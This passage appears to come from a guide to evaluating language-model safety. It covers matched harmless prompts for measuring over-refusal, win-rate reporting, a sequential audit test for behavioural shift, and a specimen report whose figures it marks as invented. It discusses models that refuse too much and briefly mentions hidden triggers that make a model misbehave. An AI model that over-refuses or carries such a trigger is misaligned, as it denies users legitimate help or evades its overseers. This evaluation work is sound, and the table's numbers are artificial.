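Each set of harmful prompts needs a set of harmless ones in the same language and style and on the same subjects, to show whether a high safety rate comes from refusing everything. If a developer tests safety on Swahili prompts but over-refusal only on English ones, a model that refuses every Swahili request can still score well on both tests. The developer should also run the untuned model on the harmless prompts, so that readers can see how many refusals the tuning added.

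A developer who reports a win rate should name the comparator's exact version and settings, and use the same comparator for training-like and shifted prompts. The untuned model is a good choice because stored reference responses can differ in quality between datasets.

How ties are counted also matters. In Xu and colleagues' direct comparison of PPO and DPO, PPO's win rate is 42% if ties count as losses, 56% if they count as half a win, and 58% if they are left out. Developers can avoid confusion by publishing wins, losses and ties separately.

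### Check whether behaviour has changed since the last test

Developers often update a model after testing it. Repeating the full evaluation each time is expensive, and checking an ordinary significance test after every batch of prompts produces too many false alarms. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that an auditor can check as often as they like and stop at any time.

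The test works like a series of bets that the model has changed. The auditor gives each prompt to the old and new models and scores both responses, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier results, tries to predict how the scores will differ. An imaginary stake starts at $W_0=1$ and changes with each prompt:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi_{t-1}(b_t)-\phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

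Here $b_t$ and $b'_t$ are the scores of the old and new models' responses, and $\epsilon$ is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. If $\epsilon$ is zero and the models behave alike, the bets are fair and the stake doesn't grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The auditor can therefore report a change as soon as the stake reaches 20, and the false alarm rate will be no more than 5% however often they check. If the behaviour has changed, the network learns to make profitable bets. A stake that grew by 1% with each prompt would reach 20 after about 300 prompts.

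Richter and colleagues evaluated the test with RealToxicityPrompts and Perspective API. They fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models to remove their safety behaviour and saved ten versions of each. For Llama 3, even with the versions closest to the original, the test detected almost 80% of changes within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%.

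The tolerance setting matters because an exact test will eventually detect even trivial changes. Richter and colleagues measured how far Llama 3's toxicity scores moved when they changed only its sampling settings, and used this distance (0.0038) as a strict tolerance. The test still detected changes in all five versions of the model they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, which had become more toxic. One of those versions was more toxic than a model another developer had tuned to refuse less. With a much larger tolerance, the test did not detect most of these changes, so an auditor should choose the tolerance before seeing the results.

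An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, and they may have improved. The test can also miss changes confined to a few prompts, such as a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. It compares two models on the same prompts, so it doesn't measure a generalisation gap. But an auditor can run it separately on training-like and shifted prompts, which might reveal that an update made the model less safe only on the shifted ones. Perspective API is about to close, so new toxicity audits will need another classifier.

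### A specimen report

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer used DPO to tune a model on 20,000 English chat comparisons. The training-like test uses new prompts from the same source, and the shifted test uses prompts that ask for poems and stories. People labelled 400 harmless and 100 harmful responses for each test to measure the judge's errors. Harmful response rates are corrected for those errors unless marked "raw", and margins are for 95% intervals.

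| Measure (invented data) | Training-like prompts | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, all independent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AUC against the training prompts | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Common / rare harms | 86% / 14% | 61% / 39% |
| Judge's sensitivity / specificity | 90% / 98% | 80% / 97% |
| Harmful responses, untuned | 41.4% ± 4.5 | 45.9% ± 6.2 |
| Harmful responses, tuned (raw) | 6.0% | 12.5% |
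| Harmful responses, tuned | 4.5% ± 2.3 | 12.3% ± 3.5 |
| Common harms, untuned / tuned | 40.0% / 2.0% | 42.0% / 4.8% |
| Rare harms, untuned / tuned | 50.0% / 20.0% | 52.0% / 24.0% |
| Worst category, tuned | Stalking, 24% (50 prompts) | Stalking, 35% (120 prompts) |
| Untuned, at the training mix | 41.4% | 43.4% |
| Tuned, at the training mix | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Tuned, range over three seeds | 3.9% to 5.6% | 10.6% to 15.1% |
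| Over-refusal, untuned (400 harmless prompts) | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Over-refusal, tuned (400 harmless prompts) | 3.0% ± 1.7 | 6.5% ± 2.4 |
| Win rate against the untuned model, no ties (raw) | 78% ± 2.6 | 71% ± 2.8 |

The tuned model's harmful response rate is 7.8 points higher on the shifted prompts. The larger share of rare harms accounts for 4.8 of these points. With the mix of harms held constant, the gap is 3.0 points for the tuned model and 2.0 for the untuned model, so the base-corrected gap is 1.0 point. Its margin of error is about seven points either way, because it combines the errors in four rates.

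The developer can claim that tuning made the model much safer on poems and stories, but not that the improvement transferred fully. Rare harms remain a problem on both tests, and over-refusal rose more on the shifted prompts. Adding human labels would probably reduce the uncertainty faster than adding prompts. This is because the largest source of error in the untuned model's rate of harmful responses on the shifted prompts is the judge's sensitivity, which the developer measured on only 100 harmful responses.
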